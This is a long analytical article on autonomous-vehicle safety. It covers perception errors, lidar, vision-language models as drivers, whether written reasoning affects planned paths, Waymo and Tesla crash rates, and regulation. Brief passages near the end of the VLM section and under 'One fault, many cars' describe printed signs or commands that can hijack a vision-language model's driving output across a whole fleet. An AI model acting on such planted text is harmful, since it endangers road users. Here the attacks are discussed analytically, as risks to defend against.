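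Retraining AlexNet on unusual poses fixed most of its errors on the objects it was retrained on, but few of its errors on new objects of the same kinds. This suggests that simulation would have to provide many different objects of each kind, as well as many poses. A world model could cheaply generate hundreds of different overturned buses, which might help more than additional poses of one bus.

Generated data can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Videos show what smoke looks like but contain no lidar measurements of it, so a world model could generate realistic camera images of smoke with unrealistic laser reflections. A car trained on this data would learn to expect the wrong lidar readings. Engineers also have to request the right scenes, and an engineer who has never heard of a traffic break won't request one, at least until a car has handled one badly, for example by trying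 to overtake the police. Even recording real scenes may not be enough, as Waymo's school bus violations continued after a software fix and a day of collecting data with Austin's school district.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A car does not need to recognise everything if it can tell when its recognition is unreliable. A detector of unfamiliar inputs calculates a score u(x) for each input and flags the input when

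u(x) > t

where t is a threshold. The simplest score is one minus the network's confidence. Others measure how far the input's feature vector is from those of the nearest training examples, much as Papernot and McDaniel's check does.

Any threshold produces both missed and false alarms. Imagine that a car meets 100,000 objects, of which 100 are unfamiliar. With invented but plausible rates, three thresholds would give these results:

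| Threshold | Unfamiliar objects flagged | Unfamiliar objects missed | Familiar objects flagged by mistake | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 999 | 7.4% |
| High | 50 | 50 | 100 | 33% |

Most flags are false alarms at every threshold because familiar objects are much more common than unfamiliar ones. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, as with phantom braking.

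How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how the car responds to them. At a low threshold, it can slow down gently. Slowing from 30 to 20 mph shortens the braking distance by more than half. At a higher threshold, the car could treat the object as solid and possibly a person, leave more room, ask a remote worker for help, or pull over. Stopping is the last resort because it is dangerous on a freeway.

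Measured gains are large for inputs that look very different from the training data and small for inputs that look similar. For example, training on noise made Hein's network far less confident about images of house numbers, but it remained confident about unfamiliar objects in photographs that resembled its training images.

Many of the driverless fleets' failures also involved familiar objects, such as traffic cones or a school bus, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs is not designed to flag. The Waymo that drove into floodwater already had the kind of warning that such a detector provides.

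### Redundant sensing

A lidar measures distance without recognising anything. It sends out a laser pulse and times the reflection:

distance = speed of light × time / 2

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A reflection that returns after 200 billionths of a second comes from about 30 metres away. The roof of an overturned truck produces many such reflections across the lane, showing that something solid is there regardless of the truck's orientation or whether it is painted like the sky. A simple rule to brake for any large group of points above the road surface could stop the car before a classifier had identified the object. A camera-only system has to infer the obstacle from the image, using learned features that may be unreliable when the view is unusual.

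A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. The chance that both miss an obstacle is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera has missed)

If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of obstacles and their errors are unrelated, they will both miss the same obstacle in one case out of 10,000. But heavy rain and fog affect both sensors together. If the lidar misses 30% of the obstacles that the camera misses, both sensors will miss 30 obstacles in 10,000. That is fewer than the 100 the camera would miss alone, but 30 times as many as if the errors were unrelated.

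Lidar's practical safety benefit is hard to determine. Waymo's cars have lidar and Tesla's do not, but they also differ in their software, maps, routes and use of human supervisors, so comparing their crash rates can't isolate lidar's effect. A fair test would run the same software with and without lidar data on the same recorded drives. Detection also doesn't guarantee safety, since the car that hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe had a lidar and detected her in time.

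Lidar doesn't help a car recognize that a lane is closed, because the lane is empty and the gaps between the cones are often wide enough to drive through. The closure is a convention about what drivers may do, and measuring the distances between objects doesn't reveal it. Similarly, a good lidar may record the position of an officer's arm during a hand signal, but the car must still work out that the person is directing traffic, which vehicles the signal is for and how long the instruction lasts.

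### Vision-language models as drivers or advisers

Vision-language models might supply this missing knowledge. They learn from enormous collections of text and pictures, including descriptions of roadworks, police procedures and floods that a driving fleet may never have recorded. A model could therefore have learned about traffic breaks from text alone. Some research systems use such a model to drive. Others use it to recommend a manoeuvre in words, which a faster network converts into a path. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) reports one team's finding that adding such recommendations worked better than using the sensor data alone.

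For any of this to help, the model has to base its answers on the road in front of it. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested 12 models, and also gave them completely black images in place of the camera pictures. On multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving, where guessing would score about 33%, four of the models got these scores:

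| Model | With the picture | With a black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, large version | 60.0% | 23.5% |

People scored 93.3% with the pictures. The questions mentioned which camera had recorded an object and where it appeared in the image, and models could use these clues to guess. GPT-4o scored the same with and without the pictures, so they gave it no overall advantage. It may still have used them, since it may have got different questions right each time. The large Qwen2-VL model's score dropped steeply without the pictures, which is a better result because a model should do badly without them.

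The models seldom reported that an image was too poor to use. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the problem in the question, for example by saying that the picture was dark, GPT-4o's accuracy on dark pictures fell by 13 percentage points. Some models began to answer that they couldn't tell, which is safer than a confident guess, but a driving system has to notice darkness without being told. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes methods that let a model abstain when its answer is unreliable. For models that answer in words, this amounts to detecting unfamiliar inputs.

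In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six small open models yes-or-no driving questions. They also added generated fog, rain and snow to pictures of clear scenes and asked the same questions again. The models changed their answers between the clear and altered versions for only 13% to 39% of the pairs. These percentages are hard to judge because even a perfect model would not change every answer. Fog is a reason to turn on the headlights, for example, but it doesn't alter whether a traffic light is red.

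Their results on bias are clearer. PaliGemma and SmolVLM both answered 66.7% of the bad-weather questions correctly. PaliGemma did about equally well whether the right answer was "yes" or "no", while SmolVLM got 85.8% right when it was "no" and only 43.8% when it was "yes". A car that used SmolVLM to check for hazards would often get a false "no", and this bias can't be seen in the overall score. Most of the models also struggled with negative wording. On negated versions of the weather questions, where guessing would score 50%, five of the six models scored between 37% and 52%, and the sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 73.4%.

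### Small models and distant objects

Memory limits which models can run on a car's computer. Theodoridis and colleagues note that a widely used computer has 64 gigabytes, while a model with 78 billion weights needs about 156 gigabytes for the weights alone. They therefore tested models with fewer than 4 billion weights on simple questions about objects 5 to 50 metres away, such as whether anyone was crossing or what colour a traffic light was. The best model averaged about 60%, compared with about 85% for people. The human figure is approximate because only 23 people took part, answering 62 questions each.

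All the small models did little better than guessing when asked whether a pedestrian in a real street scene was walking left or right, while people answered correctly 92% of the time. A model with 78 billion weights did no better than guessing, so a larger computer wouldn't fix this weakness.

Distant objects are harder to recognise because an object ten times as far away covers about a hundredth of the area in the image. A car at 45 mph would reach a pedestrian 50 metres ahead in 2.5 seconds, so if the model recognises the pedestrian only at 20 metres, less than half of that time is left to react.

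A follow-up study, *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026), looked for where the information gets lost. The researchers made pairs of simulated pictures that differed in one respect, such as which of a truck's indicators was flashing. They trained simple classifiers to tell the two pictures in each pair apart using the models' internal activations. These classifiers detected a pedestrian almost perfectly at up to 20 metres and less well at 30 to 50. They found much weaker signs of which way a pedestrian was facing.

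In other cases, the model gave the wrong answer even though its internal activations contained the right one. With a truck 5 metres away, a classifier could read the flashing indicator almost perfectly from InternVL3.5's final layer, but the model's own answers were close to chance. Better training in connecting images to words might correct this kind of error, but a sharper camera would not. The one model trained on driving questions showed much the same pattern as the others, so that training was not enough.

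All the models in these tests are small, old or both, and stronger ones may do better. But a stronger model would also have to run on the car's hardware and respond in time. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason in words, concludes that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. If a model takes two seconds to write out its reasoning, a car at 45 mph travels 40 metres in that time.

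### Whether the stated reasons affect the driving

A driving model that explains itself seems easier to trust and to correct. This is only true if the explanation affects what the car does. Many of these models produce a planned path from three inputs:

path = f(V, E, R)

If changing the model's written reasoning leaves the car's path unchanged when the camera view and the car's recent motion stay the same, that reasoning isn't controlling how the car drives.

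*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared models trained with different information. Leaving out the written reasoning made little difference to how well they planned, but leaving out the car's own motion and its navigation instructions made their planning much worse. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) argues, however, that comparing separately trained models can't show whether any one model's path depends on its text. It proposes editing the text directly, and removing an object from the camera image to check whether the reasons and the path change together.

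*CausalDriveBench* (2026) made edits of this kind in two driving models, AlpaMayo-1.5 and OpenREAD. It inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration for the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either the camera view or the car's recent motion. OpenREAD's text had a small effect once the camera view was removed, and AlpaMayo's had no measurable effect.

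This weakens the argument from common sense. A model could write that a patrol car weaving across the lanes means traffic should stay back, then plan a path around it. Crash investigators also couldn't treat the text as a record of why the car acted. Learning to write reasons may still improve a network's driving, even if the finished network doesn't use the text. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model decides. When people assessed a leading driving model, better reasoning did not consistently go with better paths. A new training method improved faithfulness by 4% over the best existing way of aligning reasons with actions, and by 18% over training on path errors alone.

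Letting a model's text output control the car creates another risk. In the *CHAI* experiments, the model's answer was used as the command, and a printed sign could change it. Allowing the model only to make the car more cautious would limit this risk, but the model then couldn't be used to get a stopped car moving when it was safe to go.

### Remote human assistance

When a driverless car can't resolve a situation, it can send pictures and a question to a remote worker. The worker usually answers the question or suggests a route, while the car's software continues to control the car. This adds human common sense in the rare cases where the car needs it, and one worker can serve many cars.

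Remote help works best when the car is stationary or moving slowly. At 45 mph, a car covers 100 metres in the five seconds a worker might take to connect, and the worker must then understand the scene. The car must also detect that it needs help, so no worker reviews an error that the car makes confidently. The worker sees only what the cameras send and may answer too quickly, as when a Waymo in Austin sent a query about whether a school bus had active signals and received the wrong answer.

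The number of workers that a fleet needs depends on how many cars ask at once:

time to clear the requests = number of requests × minutes per request / number of workers

In a hypothetical fleet, cars normally send ten workers a total of 200 requests an hour, and each request takes one worker a minute. The workers can handle an hour's requests in 20 minutes. If a power cut disables the traffic signals and 500 cars request confirmation at once, the workers need 50 minutes, and the last car may block a junction for most of that time. Nearby cars may then send further requests because of the blockage. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 overwhelmed Waymo's staff in this way.

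Hiring enough workers for the busiest hour would leave most of them idle the rest of the year. It would be cheaper to share answers between cars. Once a worker confirms that the traffic signals in a district are out, the company can notify every car there, and the cars can treat each junction as a four-way stop without contacting a worker again. Sharing would also spread a worker's mistake to every car, so a second person should check any answer that affects a whole district.

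## What the failures imply for deploying autonomous vehicles

Driverless cars have entered closed freeway lanes, passed school buses that were loading children and driven into floodwater they had detected. Few attentive people would make those mistakes. Yet Waymo's cars, which have the best-documented record, are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. A decision about deployment has to consider both facts, and the crash figures deserve as much scrutiny as the errors.

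### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The most recent figures are Waymo's own and cover the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company takes its crash counts from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and its human crash rates from police and traffic records for the counties where it operates, weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most. At these rates, human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while Waymo's cars had three. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, used a similar method for the first 56.7 million miles.

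*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study in which the reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare its liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers in the same zip codes. Waymo had two bodily injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance.

The most independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Driverless-car companies must report scrapes that a person would never mention to the police, so *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reviewed the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*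 (2026). Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports a rate of 4.06 for human drivers.

| Figures from | Driverless miles | Compared with | Outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Local drivers, surface streets | Death or serious injury | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Local drivers, surface streets | Any injury | 82% | 79% to 85% |
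| Waymo, peer-reviewed | 56.7 million | Local drivers, same road types | Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insured drivers, same zip codes | Bodily injury claim | 92% | 72% to 99% |
| IIHS | About 50 million | All drivers, same areas | Police-reportable crash | 68% | 60% to 76% |

The interval for the peer-reviewed study comes from the study itself. We calculated the others from the numbers of crashes or claims, assuming that these are independent and that the human rates are exact. These intervals account for chance variation but not for a badly chosen comparison.

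Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 of these, compared with 169 expected, and they make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Other drivers probably caused most of them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. If phantom braking were making Waymos unusually easy to hit from behind, other vehicles should have rear-ended them more often.

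### Objections to the comparison

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, and that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them in the human figures probably understates Waymo's advantage. If people drove 40% of their miles on freeways, for example, their crash rate on other roads would be 4.06 × 0.78 / 0.60, or about 5.3 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 76% instead of 68%. The more serious limit is that none of these figures measures how safe the cars are on freeways, in snow or on rural roads. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

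The Inquirer also points out that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This explains only some of the reduction in injuries. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by 82%, the same percentage as injury crashes. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%.

A third concern is that Waymo supplies much of the data. Federal law obliges it to report crashes, and hiding a serious one would be difficult and risky, but it publishes its mileage voluntarily and even IIHS had to rely on that number. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police:

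corrected rate = reported rate / (1 − 0.32)

Without this correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Local rates matter more, because Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 for San Francisco and 1.95 for Phoenix. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 is 66% below even the Phoenix rate. The sources differ most on San Francisco, where IIHS found a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may affect the IIHS result.

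Streetsblog also considers the human standard far too low, because the average includes drunk, sleepy and speeding drivers, as well as old cars with few safety features. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. There is no good crash rate for such drivers, because traffic records do not separate the miles that people drive sober and alert. The Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with people driving recent cars, and still found a 90% reduction in bodily injury claims. The finding that Waymo is safer than the average driver on these streets is therefore sound, though exactly how much safer is less certain.

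### Tesla's robotaxis

Most other companies publish too little data to calculate a comparable crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage and can be done for every company that files federal reports. But a company that halved every kind of crash would still have the same mix, so this method cannot show whether its cars are safe.

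Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car to monitor it. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026. It calculated that the robotaxis' crash rate was four times that of Tesla's own customers and eight times that of Americans in general, who it said crash once every 500,000 miles.

The estimate that Tesla's robotaxis crashed eight times as often as human drivers is probably too high. According to Waymo's page, the police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. That is one crash every 540,000 miles, but one crashed vehicle every 304,000 miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The second rate is the right comparison because a robotaxi fleet counts its own crashed vehicles. At that rate, human drivers would have 2.6 crashes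 in 800,000 miles. Tesla's 14 also include very minor incidents. If only 22% would have reached the police, as in the IIHS sample, the fleet had about three comparable crashes. The true share may be higher, since federal rules changed in 2025 to leave out more of the smallest incidents. Tesla's early record still looks unimpressive, since the cars had a monitor on board and even three crashes would be no better than the human rate.

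Tesla's later claims concern cars without a monitor. In July, the company reported 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By October, it claimed no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. This total excludes miles driven with a monitor and miles driven by test vehicles. If Tesla removes monitors first where its software performs best, the driverless miles will also be the easiest.

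By late November, NHTSA's database of driverless systems held 43 reports about Tesla's robotaxis. The median speed before a crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months*, which cites Electrek. One Cybercab drove into a large water-filled pothole, and another crossed a sidewalk and dropped off a curb. Four more crashes involved Cybercabs with test drivers, and two of those caused minor injuries. Tesla withheld its descriptions of these four crashes as confidential, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong.

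People caused or failed to prevent some of the robotaxi incidents. In five of the 36 reports available in September, a remote operator had taken control before the collision, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*. One operator steered a car into a metal fence at 8 mph. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February that its remote staff advise the software but do not drive.

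### What mileage can prove

How much a crash-free record shows depends on how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). Setting this chance to 5% gives r = ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. If a fleet has had no crashes of a certain kind in n miles, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. Tesla's 380,000 miles would have shown only that its injury rate was below 7.9 per million miles, even if "notable" covered every injury. The human rate that Waymo uses for Austin is 3.25, so that record couldn't show that Tesla was safer than human drivers. With 3.11 million miles, the limit falls to 0.96, which is well below the human rate if Tesla's count is complete and its streets are similar. It doesn't establish that Tesla is as safe as Waymo, whose rate is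 0.67.

Deaths are much rarer, at 1.10 per 100 million miles driven in the United States in the first nine months of 2025, according to an early NHTSA estimate cited in School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications*.

| Outcome | Human rate | Miles without one needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 per million | 0.8 million |
| Airbag inflates | 1.61 per million | 1.9 million |
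| Death or serious injury | 0.21 per million | 14 million |
| Death | 1.10 per 100 million | 273 million |

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a slightly lower death rate, they calculated a requirement of 275 million miles, which 100 test cars would take about 12.5 years to cover driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. They concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving before selling rides.

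Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to the threshold, and at about 4 million miles a week the fleet should have passed 350 million by the end of November. However, the threshold applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo's record includes one. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The crash counts because Waymo's figures include collisions regardless of fault. With one death, the upper limit on the death rate rises from 3/n to about 4.74/n, which raises the threshold to about 431 million miles. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city driving, since it includes rural highways. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

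Mileage also goes out of date as the software changes. Waymo combines results from many software versions, which is reasonable for measuring its effect on road safety so far, but a new version can introduce a new fault, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. If a version stays in use for six weeks, the fleet drives about 24 million miles with it, which is plenty to measure its injury rate but far too little to draw any conclusion about deaths.

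A move to new roads causes a similar problem. Insurers often handle it by combining a customer's own record with an assumption about similar customers:

estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × assumed rate

Z is the credibility of the record, between 0 and 1. For Waymo's record on city streets, Z might be close to 1 when applied to another sunny city with a similar layout. It should be much lower for freeways, and the closures the cars entered in 2026 support that caution.

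### A long tail of surprises

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of surprise, such as a traffic break or a mattress falling from a van, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. A fleet would then meet a surprise about every 10,000 miles. If it drove 4 million miles a week, it would meet about 400 a week, nearly all of different kinds. Completely fixing one kind would remove only 0.01% of the total, so engineers who fixed one kind a week would take 96 years to halve the number of surprises.

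Koopman made this kind of argument in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). It explains why a recall that works perfectly may have little effect on how often a fleet does something strange, and how strange errors can coexist with a low crash rate. Waymo has about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, and over that distance its cars would meet 150 of these hypothetical surprises. Even if surprises caused every injury crash, at most one surprise in 150 would lead to an injury. A car that keeps its distance and brakes early can misunderstand most of the rare things it meets and still cause little harm.

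In practice, some kinds of surprise are more common than others, which makes the outlook more hopeful. If 100 kinds account for half of all surprises, 100 good fixes will halve the total. One fix may also cover many kinds. For example, a rule that towed objects follow the tow truck would apply to many different objects. A fleet therefore improves faster when its fixes are more general. The school bus and freeway errors returned after Waymo's updates, which suggests that some of its fixes were narrow.

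### Caution and the cost of delay

Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that, besides being safer on average, a driverless car must avoid driving that would count as negligent in a person and must not shift risk onto vulnerable people. If a fleet prevented 100 deaths in crashes caused by drunk drivers but killed five children at school bus stops, total deaths would fall by 95. But the children would be different victims who had been safe from this danger, and the company could have protected them by making its cars stop for the bus. We don't excuse a human driver for passing a stopped school bus just because he has avoided many other crashes.

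The argument against waiting is that human drivers keep killing people in the meantime. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves modelled what would happen if the United States allowed driverless cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early deployment saved more lives in most of their scenarios, sometimes hundreds of thousands more over several decades. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" human drivers' record.

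Both arguments are good, and they conflict less than they seem to, because regulators can restrict some driving without banning all of it. In early 2026, Waymo estimated that its fleet was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, taking the whole fleet off the road for a year would lead to about 46 more such crashes. But suppose a restriction near schools removed 1% of the fleet's miles, and human drivers replaced all of them. If those miles had the fleet's average safety benefit, the restriction would lead to one more serious-injury crash every 800 days. That is a small enough increase to accept where cars are repeatedly breaking a rule that protects children. The case against delay is strong for Waymo's ordinary city driving but weak for the particular situations its cars handle badly.

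The argument that delay leads to more deaths is also weaker for companies that have not shown a benefit comparable to Waymo's. Waymo's record provides little evidence about the safety of Tesla's or Zoox's software, and a company can't make this argument until it publishes enough data to show that its own cars save lives.

### One fault, many cars

Human drivers make most of their mistakes separately. If 1,000 drivers each have a 0.1% chance of breaking down in the road on any given day, about one does so each day, and the police can cope. If 1,000 autonomous cars share a fault that stops them all together once every 1,000 days, the average is still one car a day, but on the bad day all 1,000 block the streets and ambulances can't get through. Engadget reports that something like this has happened in Wuhan, China, where a malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road.

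The confidence intervals also assume that crashes are independent, so they are too narrow if one bad update can cause several. Crash counts would be slow to reveal such an update. Waymo's fleet has about 2.7 injury crashes a week, and five or more will occur by chance in about one week in seven. If an update doubled the rate, Waymo's engineers might need a month of injury data to be sure. Near misses and traffic violations are much more frequent and can give an earlier warning, so there is good reason to take it seriously when a car illegally passes a school bus, even if nobody is hurt.

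Some errors damage public trust out of proportion to their number. Cruise lost its driverless permits after one terrible crash and its handling of the aftermath, and later closed its robotaxi business. People seem to judge a driver partly by whether they can imagine making the same mistake. But in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), the IIHS study's lead author, Eric Teoh, calls Waymo's crashes "less egregious" than human drivers' because its cars don't run off the road into trees. Someone hit by a drunk driver is no better off because the error is familiar, so regulators shouldn't treat strangeness as a harm in itself. A bizarre error is still useful evidence, because it suggests that the software lacks something a competent driver has, and the same gap may cause more dangerous errors elsewhere.

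Crash rates can't predict deliberate tampering. The 3/n rule assumes that dangerous events happen by chance, but an attacker chooses the time and place. So far, people have mostly used simple methods. In 2023, for example, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The tests on production cars suggest that a stranger with stickers would usually fail. But a pattern or printed command that works on one car may work on every car with the same software, so a rare success could affect a whole fleet. Attacks on the update system or the remote-assistance link would be worse, since they wouldn't depend on fooling the cameras.

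### What regulators can do

American federal rules set standards for brakes, lights and crash protection, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. The rules do not require a company to prove that its software can drive. NHTSA acts mainly after vehicles are on the road, by investigating defects and overseeing recalls. It can also check whether a recall's remedy worked, as it is now doing with Waymo's recall over school buses, but by then the fleet has driven many more miles.

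NHTSA could learn more if it required better data. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so nobody can calculate most fleets' crash rates. Crash counts are misleading without mileage. For example, accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet expanded, while the rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times. IIHS wants a national system that collects both crash and mileage data. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every crash report by hand will not be practical as fleets grow. Regulators could also require companies to report how often their cars encounter closed lanes, stopped school buses and officers directing traffic.

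Under rules California adopted in 2026, the DMV can limit where, when or in what conditions a company's cars drive, or how many it runs, instead of suspending its whole permit as it did with Cruise. The freeway ban on Waymo leaves its better-tested city service running and, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports, puts the burden of proof on the company. California police previously could not write a ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law, because there was no driver to receive it, but since July 2026 they have been able to issue a notice to the company.

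Technical standards aim to address safety problems before vehicles reach the road. ISO 26262 covers broken parts and malfunctioning software. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are still unsafe, such as a neural network that mistakes the roof of a truck in a camera image for open sky. Under this standard, engineers identify the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the known ones, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. No search can prove that every rare dangerous condition has been found, so the result depends on how much searching the company considers enough. UL 4600, which Koopman helped write, calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. In the United States, following these standards is generally voluntary.

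Countries that apply United Nations vehicle regulations approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale. UN Regulation 157 allows cars to drive themselves on motorways at up to 130 km/h with a driver ready to take over. Regulations 155 and 156 cover cybersecurity and software updates. In January 2026, a UN working group agreed a draft regulation for automated driving in general, which would combine a safety case with audits, tests and monitoring after approval.

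Since 2022, the European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles that include a suggested target of no more than one death in 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, a company would need to drive 30 million hours without a death to show that it meets this target, or 900 million miles at an average of 30 mph. No fleet has come close to that, so European authorities have to rely on audits, simulation and track tests to decide whether to approve a vehicle.
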